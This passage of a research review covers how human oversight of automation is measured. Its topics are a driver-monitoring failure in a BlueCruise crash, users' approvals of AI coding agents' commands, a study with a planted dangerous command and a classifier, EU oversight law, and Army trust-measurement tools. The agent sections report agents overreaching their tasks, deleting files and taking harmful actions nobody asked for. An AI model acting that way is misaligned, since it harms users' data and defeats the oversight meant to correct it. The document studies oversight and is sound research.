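| Last 5 seconds | Looks at the central screen of 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and three glances at the road lasting at most 0.4 seconds in total |
| 2 seconds | A photograph of the driver sitting upright and facing forward, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open |
| Impact | A speed of 74.7 mph, with no braking or evasive steering |

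Each alert came after the driver had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. Those five seconds before the later alert, plus 4.6 in the final period, mean that his eyes were off the road for at least 9.6 of the last 13 seconds. Yet during the last five seconds, in which the car travelled 167 metres, the monitoring software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. It issued no alert because his brief glances at the road had kept resetting the timer.

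The driver's account was different. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road and did not remember any alerts. He acknowledged that he might have glanced at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. He told the police about the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He may have been protecting himself, but people also forget most of their glances, so his answers to a questionnaire after the drive could have been just as wrong.

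The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because he relied too much on the automation. The evidence for distraction is strong because the gaze record, the two alerts and the navigation directions are consistent with one another. The photograph alone would have been misleading. It shows him facing forward, and a half-closed eye in a single frame could be a blink or a sign of sleepiness.

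The evidence for overreliance is less direct. Nobody had measured the driver's trust in BlueCruise, and people also stare at navigation screens in cars without automation. To show that he looked away because he was relying on the system, investigators would have to compare his glances with those he made when steering himself, but the car recorded gaze data only while BlueCruise was on. Overreliance is still a reasonable inference, since few people would look away for so long at 75 mph if they were steering, and he carried on after two alerts.

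Investigators lacked other data. The computer that should have recorded whether the car detected the Honda had saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The car's driver declined, through his lawyer, an interview with the NTSB. The NTSB also identified causes besides him. The car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to the Honda, and the Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment.

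### What the rules measure

UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Under the original text, published by the EU's law database EUR-Lex, the car must monitor both the driver's hands and the direction of their gaze, using head position where necessary. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. A car travelling above 10 km/h must respond to a driver who keeps looking away by these deadlines:

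| Time since the driver looked away | Latest response allowed |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 70 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in 18 seconds. The car must ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road.

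Ford's limits of five seconds for looking away and 0.2 seconds for looking back at the road match the regulation's minimum. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, which Ford's system in San Antonio failed to do. The regulation suggests requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets, or issuing a warning at once, but it sets no limit on the total time a driver may look away. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply with systems that differ greatly in strictness.

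The US has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended that the government require one and that Ford make its new cars detect distraction that builds up over many short glances. It noted that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rate cars for buyers, already have more stringent tests of driver monitoring. A poor rating may discourage buyers, but it does not stop the car from being sold.

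The UN has since relaxed the requirement to keep hands on the wheel. Amendments binding from 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) let cars start manoeuvres themselves and, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), omit requests to put hands on the wheel. Cameras therefore matter more for monitoring drivers, because a wheel sensor can show little about a driver who is allowed to let go.

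A further set, adopted in June 2026, strengthens driver monitoring but also extends hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). While UN delegates were drafting it, Norway's representative worried that these extensions would bring driver assistance too close to full automated driving, and China's asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one.

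The 2026 amendments also require manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road and report safety-critical events, which could supply some of the evidence that China asked for. But manufacturers first have to find out about those events, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners.

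## People supervising AI software agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Unlike someone supervising a partly automated car, its supervisor can leave while it works and review the result afterwards. But the result may be changes to 30 files at once, and errors in them can be harder to see than a car leaving its lane. Code with a security hole can look as tidy as code without one, and a wrong tax calculation may go unnoticed until customers complain. One person can also run several agents, so new work may arrive while she is still reading the last batch.

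Agents can also take actions that leave no trace in the code they deliver, such as deleting data or reading a file of passwords. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 203 developers separately about reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

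### What users approve, interrupt and reject

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes, although they could turn the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically after about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary.

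This is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that the user has caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 36% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. People who approve everything automatically also never get a prompt where they could refuse an action, so they have to interrupt instead. The people with 750 sessions had all signed up within the previous five months, so they were unusually heavy users from the start.

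Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

A 97% approval rate alone cannot show whether people read the prompts. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the commands are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all five, along with 25 safe commands that she would rather the agent did differently. Another rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second has only a 3% chance of stopping any given dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving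 rather than growing trust. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates, review times and reasons for rejection, and reading individual cases.

### A planted dangerous command

Researchers can learn more by planting a mistake and seeing who catches it. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that blocks risky actions without asking the user. Its published figures give this breakdown:

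| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If the testers had checked whatever the classifier let through, they would have caught only six of its 116 misses. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains some of that drop, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start.

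The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. Anthropic also sells the product that includes the classifier. It reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier each caught, but not how many safe ones each would have blocked. On the reported measure, a reviewer who rejected every command would get a perfect score by catching all 1,053 dangerous ones.

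Two other experiments are designed to measure both kinds of error, allowing unsafe actions and blocking legitimate ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about unsafe and legitimate requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action, rules that users write in advance, and automated review. It measures how much overreach each method blocks, how many necessary actions still go through, how many prompts people receive, and how much time they spend on them.

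Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. But a model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so developers may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

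### Less work, but harder

Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said that agents had reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. Both can be true if agents replace a long task with a shorter but harder one. Suppose a developer used to write code for four hours a day and would have rated that work 60 on the NASA-TLX. Now she reviews an agent's code for one hour and rates that 80. Her day is easier overall, even though that hour is more demanding. But if she spends the other three hours reviewing the work of three more agents, her day becomes harder than before. A single rating can distinguish these cases only if the researcher specifies which period and activity to rate.

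As with drone operators on a quiet shift, a low workload rating is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent did an easy task well or that the developer approved everything without reading it.

*AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a tool for debugging agents, measured workload with the TLX after each of three tasks, leaving out physical demand. People who used the tool reported less workload on all three tasks. The largest differences were in how successful and how frustrated they felt, so the tool may have made the work more satisfying without making it much less demanding.

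Developers also misjudge how much agents help them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with earlier AI tools in which experienced programmers believed they had worked faster but took 19% longer. A newer problem with online surveys is that an AI may fill them in. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 responses, after excluding 251 for speed alone. One rejected response had an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

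### Estimating workload from a submarine's instruments

Security analysts already receive more machine output than they can read. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said that 83% were false alarms. Reading a day's alerts at one minute each would take about 75 hours. AI agents that investigate alerts add to this reading, because someone is supposed to check the reasoning they write for each one.

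The usual solution is to show people only the cases that look riskiest or that the model is least certain about. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes the reviewer always has the same capacity. In their example, a submarine sailor who operates the combat systems would also watch a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. They propose estimating the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. Tracking more than 15 other vessels, making three manoeuvres within an hour or sailing at periscope depth would each count as high workload, and sailing deep would count as low.

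The software would then handle each alert automatically, ask the sailor to check one step of the reasoning, ask for a full check, or send the alert to experts ashore. Fewer low-value alerts would reach the sailor during busy periods, and more would when the submarine is connected to outside networks and therefore more exposed to attack.

The paper describes a design and reports no experiment. Conklin and colleagues present their central claim, that such data predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and they say that the rules need calibration. They assume that low workload means spare capacity, which is doubtful because people who have had little to do for hours often monitor badly. They also argue that the conditions which raise workload cut the crew off from help ashore. Under their rules, however, workload is highest near the surface, where the submarine can communicate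 unless it has to stay silent, and lowest deep down, where it cannot.

The design offers a way to test the hypothesis, because the software would regularly send the sailor alerts it would otherwise handle itself. If some of these contained known errors, researchers could compare how many the sailor caught at high and low estimated workload. They would still have to separate the effects of tiredness and skill from those of the submarine's circumstances, because the estimate contains no information about the individual sailor.

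### What to ask someone who supervises agents

SAGAT, the test that freezes a simulation to ask what the operator knows, suits software agents better in some ways than it suits aircraft. Pausing an agent endangers nobody, and its log records what it has done, so researchers could use the test during real work. Here are some questions for a developer with three agents running:

| Level | Question | Where the right answer comes from |
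|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agents are waiting for you? | The logs |
| 1 | Has agent A read any files outside the project? | The logs |
| 2 | Do agent A's tests cover the function it changed? | A test coverage report |
| 2 | Is agent B still doing only what you asked? | Another developer's judgement |
| 3 | What will agent C's next command delete if you approve it? | Running the command on a copy of the system |

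The question about agent B matters because an agent can do more than it was asked to do without breaking any permission rule. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did this.

A developer can look most of this up, so testing her memory of it at a random moment is of little use. She needs to know it when she approves an action or accepts the finished work. Researchers could therefore ask her, right after an approval, what the command would do. A wrong answer might be the fault of the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, although the script could contain anything.

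*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* offers a way to separate the prompt's effect from the reviewer's. Two of its four interfaces present the same facts about what the agent has done, one in chronological order and the other organised by their combined consequences. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer list and to upload files, and only the two together would leak the list. The experiment measures comprehension, decision time, workload and how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

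### When approving without reading is justified

Reading a command is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. Suppose reading takes 20 seconds, one command in 2,000 would do damage, and the reader would catch half of those. Preventing one accident then takes 4,000 commands, or about 22 hours of reading. If she catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it takes about 82 hours. Careless reading is therefore hard to justify unless an accident would be very serious, and in those cases a reviewer who misses most dangerous commands is poor protection.

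The harm from an accident depends on the action. Overwriting a scratch file sets a developer back minutes, while deleting a company's customer database could set the company back months. Approving edits unread is reasonable when the developer can undo them and will review the code later, but it is reckless for commands that delete or send data. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, properties that limit the harm from a mistake.

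Researchers should therefore record unread approvals separately for harmless and risky actions, just as they need to record reliance on a pothole detector separately for clear weather and fog. They also need the rate of damaging commands, which requires carefully checking a sample of commands. The 290 file-damage reports cannot provide this rate because they include only cases that went wrong. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those cases, and uninformative prompts to 31.

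Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers. They may be overconfident, but people who use agents heavily are also more likely to hear of incidents, and they may keep better backups. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What EU law requires

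Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. This category would include an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not an ordinary coding agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

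These rules do not apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 set their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

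Article 14 does not explain how to measure whether oversight is effective, and no binding EU method exists. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of any ground truth for "safe enough" on which to base a threshold. Researchers can still test parts of the requirement. They can check whether overseers understand a system's limits by asking questions with correct answers, and measure overreliance by planting errors.

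A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), comes closest to an official method. It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose. For example, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose to test whether the doctor corrects it. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could lead to an actual mistake. Some systems might be able to use a safer version, as in Anthropic's experiment, where approving the planted request does nothing.

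The guide sets no pass mark and does not specify how many errors to plant. Both omissions matter because an overseer who catches eight of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate every action, even when there are many. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after more prompts, which is a reason to doubt this advice. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that someone who monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who has to approve each decision.

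A European standard may eventually settle some of this. The German standards body, DIN, published a draft of the standard's part on human oversight in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses called "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". The testing clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to describe a method in detail. To speed up its AI standards, the European standards organisation has decided to let drafts with a positive response skip the final vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If that applies to this draft, any improvements commenters suggested to the testing clause will have to wait for the next version.

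## The US Army's trust toolkit for mixed teams of people and machines

Most of the instruments described so far measure one operator's view of one system. The US Army, however, has been testing crews of several soldiers who together control several robotic combat vehicles. A soldier in such a crew may trust the robot but doubt the colleague who steers it, and her trust in both may change within an hour. The Army Research Laboratory built a software platform called the Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) to track trust across a whole team. Version 1.0 sends out questionnaires and analyses crew members' radio conversations.

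### Five kinds of measure

Researchers studying mixed teams of people and machines have many trust measures to choose from, and *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes deciding when to use which as "an overwhelming and tedious process". Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022) proposed the concept for a toolkit in *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams*, and the HAT3 software was developed from it. The concept drew on published research and on laboratory and field studies, and sorted the candidate measures into five kinds, according to *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022). The last column of the table below gives the progress that Brewer (2023) reported in October 2023 in *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams*.

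| Kind | Examples | Progress in HAT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Questionnaires about trust in people or technology | In version 1.0 |
| Communication | Who speaks to whom, how much, and in what words | In version 1.0 |
| Physiological | Heart rate and its variability, pupil size | Under way |
| Behavioural | Eye movements, use of the controls | Planned |
| Affective | Facial expressions | Planned |

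Questionnaires record trust only when someone stops to answer, which a crew under fire cannot do, so there is a case for using other measures as well. Crews already talk over headsets, so analysing their speech requires no extra effort from them.

### Running a study

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) explains how to use version 1.0. The researcher's computer runs the main program, and each participant's computer runs two smaller ones that display the questionnaires and send the answers to a database. The researcher names the study, selects the questionnaire module, the communication module or both, and creates stages, such as before, during and after a mission. She assigns questionnaires to each stage and, if she wants to analyse speech, selects the layout of the crew's radio networks.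 During the experiment she chooses a stage, ticks the participants who should answer and clicks "Send Surveys", and a notification appears on their screens.

The toolkit includes ten trust questionnaires, ranging from five to 40 items. Four measure people's general readiness to trust others or technology, and six measure trust in a particular system. The ten include the Jian scale, whose validity remains in question. Brewer counts 30 further self-report measures on related topics, and Neubauer and colleagues mention stress, team cohesion and simulator sickness.

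HAT3 makes these questionnaires easy to give out but offers little help in choosing between them. Neubauer and colleagues say no single approach suits every case and leave the choice to the researcher. They also say HAT3 can assess one person's trust in another, but all six of its questionnaires about current trust concern machines. A researcher who wants to know whether the gunner trusts the driver would have to add a questionnaire.

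The researcher double-clicks a person's name to see that person's results as raw answers or coloured bars. To compare several people, she selects them along with a questionnaire and a range of dates. Each person appears as a vertical bar whose fill runs from red for low trust to green for high, with an outline in that person's own colour. The team's trust score is the average of its members' answers, so three soldiers at 6 out of 7 and one at 2 give a score of 5, even though that soldier's low score matters more than the average if she steers the robot.

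### Who talks, and for how long

In the laboratory where the Army developed HAT3, crew members press a button to talk on one of several radio networks, such as one for the people in a vehicle and one for commanders. Neubauer and colleagues describe displays that change in real time, but in the user guide the researcher loads a file of button presses and transcripts recorded during an experiment. Version 1.0 therefore analyses a crew's speech afterwards, so it suits a review of the mission but cannot prompt anyone to step in during the mission.

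The simplest of the three analyses shows how much each person talked on each network. Neubauer and colleagues describe this in one place as the number of messages and in another as time spent speaking, and the two can give different pictures. Suppose a crew of three exchanges 20 messages in ten minutes:

| | Messages | Average length | Share of messages | Share of speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
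| Commander | 12 | 3 seconds | 60% | 30% |
| Driver | 4 | 15 seconds | 20% | 50% |
| Gunner | 4 | 6 seconds | 20% | 20% |

The commander leads on one count and the driver on the other. Neither figure is surprising, because commanders give many short orders, and neither is much use for judging trust without knowledge of the crew's jobs.

The researcher can also move sliders to select part of the mission. In one example from the documentation, a single crew member accounts for 92% of the communication on the command network during a 23-second window. This is probably a share of speaking time, because a 92% share of messages would require at least 12 messages in those 23 seconds. One long order could produce that figure, so a share calculated over such a short window mostly shows whose turn it was to speak.

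### Who connects the team

The network analysis draws each person as a circle and each exchange as a line, then calculates how central each person is. For example, a commander might talk to the operators of two robots, and each operator might also talk to the gunner for the same robot, with no other exchanges.

| | Direct contacts | Pairs connected through this person | Steps to reach the other four |
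|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Each operator | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Each gunner | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first column is degree centrality. The second is betweenness centrality, which counts how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. For example, a message from one gunner to the other has to pass through both operators and the commander. The third column gives the steps used to calculate closeness centrality, and fewer steps mean a more central position.

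If the gunners start talking directly to each other, the five people form a ring. Each person then has two contacts, connects one pair and needs six steps in total to reach the other four. The commander's betweenness falls from four to one. HAT3 also calculates figures for the whole team, such as how often people reply to those who contact them and how far a few members dominate the network. The dominance figure is zero in the ring because everyone has the same position.

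Radio makes these figures harder to interpret. The recording shows who pressed the button and on which network, but several people may be listening. If the software counted everyone on a network as a recipient, then once each crew member had spoken on a shared network, they would all be in direct contact and everyone's betweenness would be zero.

### Whether talk reveals trust

The gunners in the example may have started talking because they trust each other more, but the network would look the same if they had lost confidence in the commander, found him too busy to pass on messages, or driven their robots into the same street.

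Neubauer and colleagues argue that people with high betweenness must be trusted for information to flow, so efforts to improve trust should focus on them. The first claim is reasonable, but betweenness shows only where a loss of trust would do the most damage. A commander whom everybody trusts would appear as the same large circle as one whom nobody trusts, though only the second needs help. Researchers can use the display to decide where to improve trust if they compare it with trust ratings.

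The third analysis counts words by category, such as positive emotion, perception or the past tense, and lists the 20 most common categories for each person on each network. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that more anger or swearing could be a sign of a problem with trust, but it could equally have another cause, such as a jammed gun. The categories also need adapting to the job, because soldiers use ordinary words in special ways. In one simulator study, Army researchers counting descriptive words had to exclude "red" because it was part of the platoon's call signs.

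Transcription errors add to the difficulty. The laboratory found that live transcription software was not very accurate. In the same simulator study, a different program transcribed complete mission recordings more accurately, but researchers could not easily tell which network each remark belonged to. They used the less accurate transcripts to compare speakers on a network and the more accurate ones to count words.

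### When green is not good

HAT3's colours run from red through yellow to green as trust rises. Neubauer and colleagues say this helps users notice when trust crosses a threshold and judge whether it is too low, too high or well calibrated. They do not explain how to set the threshold, and the colours cannot show whether trust is well calibrated because they reflect only the soldier's ratings, not the robot's performance. If a robot drives into ditches, a soldier who gives it full marks gets a green bar and one who gives it low marks gets a red bar.

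Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They plan a module that recommends when to intervene, and say that red may then have to mean trust that is too high or too low, and green calibrated trust. That would require data on the robot's performance, which version 1.0 does not collect but the developers plan to add.

### Seven soldiers and 300 variables

The developers say that communication flow, body signals and facial analysis show promise as measures of trust but "have yet to be fully validated". The most direct test of these candidate measures is an exploratory study, *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023). The researchers reused data from a simulator experiment on crew size and new technology. Six soldiers completed eight scenarios of about an hour each, and a seventh joined as commander for nine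 more. After each scenario, the soldiers rated their trust in the automation and in their teammates. The researchers compared these ratings with about 300 measures of speech, heart rhythm, breathing, brain activity and eye movements.

Soldiers' speech was only weakly linked to their ratings of trust and cooperation. Soldiers who trusted their teammates more in a given scenario tended to say more (a correlation of .20), and those who trusted the automation more tended to use fewer descriptive words (−.22). Soldiers whose use of small words such as "the" and "we" matched the rest of the crew's tended to report more cooperation (.22). Each of these correlations accounts for only 4–5% of the variation in ratings. Soldiers who trusted their teammates more also tended to speak in a more negative emotional tone (−.20), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, perhaps because they felt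 freer to complain. Words of agreement and the use of "I" versus "we" were unrelated to trust. None of the significant results for speech would remain significant after a strict correction for even three tests, and the team ran many more. The team did not test network centrality.

Heart rhythm varied less when soldiers trusted the automation more (a correlation of −.30 on one questionnaire) but varied more when they trusted their teammates more (.22). A drop in variability could therefore mean more trust in the automation, less trust in their teammates or harder work. Crowell and colleagues also list heart rate among the signals related to trust in teammates, but their table gives a correlation of .04, close to zero. The table for ratings of cooperation repeats the same numbers, apparently by mistake, so a real relationship may be missing from the report.

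Some brain and eye measures had much stronger correlations with answers to single questions, around .6 to .7, even after a correction for thousands of comparisons. But this analysis seems to have treated repeated answers from the same few soldiers as coming from different people. Answers to the Jian statement about being wary of the system were mostly 1 or 7. If some soldiers nearly always chose 1 and others 7, any lasting difference between the two groups' brain recordings would look like a sign of wariness. A model using three combinations of signals separated high from low wariness perfectly, which the researchers attributed partly to overfitting.

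Trust ratings were also unrelated to how long a vehicle's crew took to hit a target after it came into view (correlations between −.02 and −.09). The soldiers' answers to the trust and distrust statements on the Jian scale were unrelated to each other (−.02), which agrees with the larger studies that found two factors. A single coloured bar for that scale would hide the difference, so HAT3 should show one for trust and one for distrust.

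Crowell and colleagues note that they had few participants and that questionnaires given at the end of a scenario cannot show the changes within it that the continuous measures are meant to capture. They recommend experiments that deliberately raise and lower trust while holding other influences on the body and behaviour steady.

### Robotic vehicles at Fort Carson

The Army had already collected several kinds of trust data outside the laboratory. HAT3's developers built on earlier work with Wingman, a robotic vehicle programme. That work included an exploratory simulator study, reported in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020), to look for measures of trust and cohesion. In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested armed robotic vehicles that they controlled from inside a crewed one. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic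 Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) combined gunnery scores, questionnaires, recordings of the crews' talk and the discussions held after each exercise.

Four robot crews each fired live ammunition in seven engagements, and a score of 70 out of 100 counted as a pass. Together they passed 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews passed all seven and one passed six. The least experienced crew passed only three because it was slow to find and hit its targets.

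The same soldiers reported low to moderate trust. They used a 0-to-100 scale to rate the camera systems that showed them their surroundings, and the robot crews also rated their vehicles on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Trust in the camera systems | Robot is trustworthy | Robot is safe | Robot's autonomous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot operators | 25.9 | 1.57 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Robot gunners | 50.6 | 3.50 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
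| Crewed vehicle operators | 52.3 | – | – | – |
| Crewed vehicle gunners | 42.9 | – | – | – |

Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training, so the passing scores partly reflect work done without the automation. That makes them weak evidence that people and automation worked well together. The Army could have missed this manual work if it had judged the crews on gunnery alone.

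The low ratings may have been well calibrated, because the vehicles were early prototypes, the displays had technical faults, and safety rules limited how fast a robot could drive itself. A soldier who steers such a vehicle by hand may be making a sensible choice. HAT3 would still mark her red, and an officer who tried to raise her trust would make things worse. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reported "mostly positive reviews" of the technology from Army officials and non-commissioned officers during the same exercises. They may have been judging the vehicles' potential, whereas the crews were rating the prototypes they had used.

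The gunners' ratings are the best reason to measure trust across a team. The gunners rated the robots' self-driving poorly although they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions may have influenced them. If so, one person's bad experience could turn a whole crew against a system. To show this influence, researchers would have to question each crew member several times and check whether gunners' ratings fell after their operators' did. HAT3's scheduled questionnaires suit that design well.

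Brewer and colleagues also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6–8% of the talk, compared with 2.7% in everyday language. In the run with the lowest score, they made up about 4%. The researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is functioning and may improve on existing trust measures. With only four runs, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, a crew that finds more targets has more sightings to report, so the words may reflect success rather than trust.

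### Planned modules and later tools

Neubauer and colleagues planned to extend HAT3 well beyond trust by adding workload, situation awareness and stress, and to combine the measures into standard scores. One planned addition, VocStr, estimates workload from the sound of a person's voice and needs no sensor beyond the headset. The version that Crowell and colleagues trained matched its workload labels 90.5% of the time on new recordings. But the labels came from a formula based on whether friendly or enemy vehicles were visible, how close the enemy was and whether the crew was under fire. The result shows that a voice carries useful information about the battle, but nobody had checked the labels against the speaker's actual workload. The researchers could not confirm any relationship between the voice scores and trust.

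The laboratory was developing related software at the same time. The Toolkit for Continuous Team Assessment (T-CAT), which Brewer describes, replays mission data so that soldiers and researchers can review it together. Observers can also mark events as they happen, and built-in models estimate how effective the team is. T-CAT could supply much of what HAT3 lacks, because a fall in trust is easier to judge alongside a record of what the robot had just done. Another project, TACK, combines eye tracking with heart and brain signals to study a squad's shared situation awareness, according to Aerotech News.

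In October 2023 the heart-rate module was still in progress, and the eye-tracking and facial-expression modules were only planned. Research on such measures has continued elsewhere, for example in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), by researchers at universities in Colorado and California.

By early 2026 the Army Research Laboratory was promoting a different product, the Live, Virtual and Constructive (LVC) Toolkit, which connects real exercises with virtual and simulated ones. The U.S. Army announced an agreement with Greystones Group to add AI assistants and link data from simulations, sensors and mission systems. Kristin Schaefer-Lay, who co-wrote the 2022 concept paper on trust measurement, leads the LVC Toolkit, but the announcement does not mention HAT3 or trust. The questionnaire and communication modules are still the only parts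 of HAT3 that the laboratory's published documentation describes as working. A team that also wants to know whether its soldiers understand the situation has to run a separate test, such as SAGAT.

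## US defence test guidance, a soldiers' questionnaire and the case for a standard toolkit

HAT3 sends out questionnaires but leaves researchers to choose them. People who test military systems before the armed forces buy them must also choose their own, often with little training in psychology. The US Defense Department has published advice for them since 2024 but has not chosen a standard set of instruments.

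### Thirteen concepts and three sources of evidence

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI in May 2024. They cover AI models, the integration of AI into larger systems, trials in realistic operations, and how people work with AI. The framework on people, *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities*, is dated April 2024 and lists 13 concepts for testers to consider when planning a test. CDAO advises testers to combine records of behaviour, surveys and interviews.

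Suppose an analyst checks an AI program that marks vehicles in 200 drone images, and the program is wrong on 15 of them. The record shows that she accepted 190 of its answers, including 12 of the 15 wrong ones. In a survey she rates her trust in the program at 4 out of 7. In an interview she explains that she had ten seconds per image and checked only those that showed a road. A tester with only the survey would see moderate trust and no obvious problem. The record shows the mistakes she accepted, and the interview suggests she accepted them because of time pressure and a poor rule for choosing which images to check.

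CDAO found no suitable scales for some of the 13 concepts, including mental models and information quality. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and what it will do. Rating scales measure mental models poorly because people who misunderstand a system may be sure they understand it.

Testers could instead show the analyst ten new images, for example, and ask her to predict which ones the program will mark correctly. If the program is right 90% of the time and the images are a random sample, she could score about 90% by predicting success every time. The testers should therefore choose five images that the program gets right and five that it gets wrong, so that this strategy would score only 50%.

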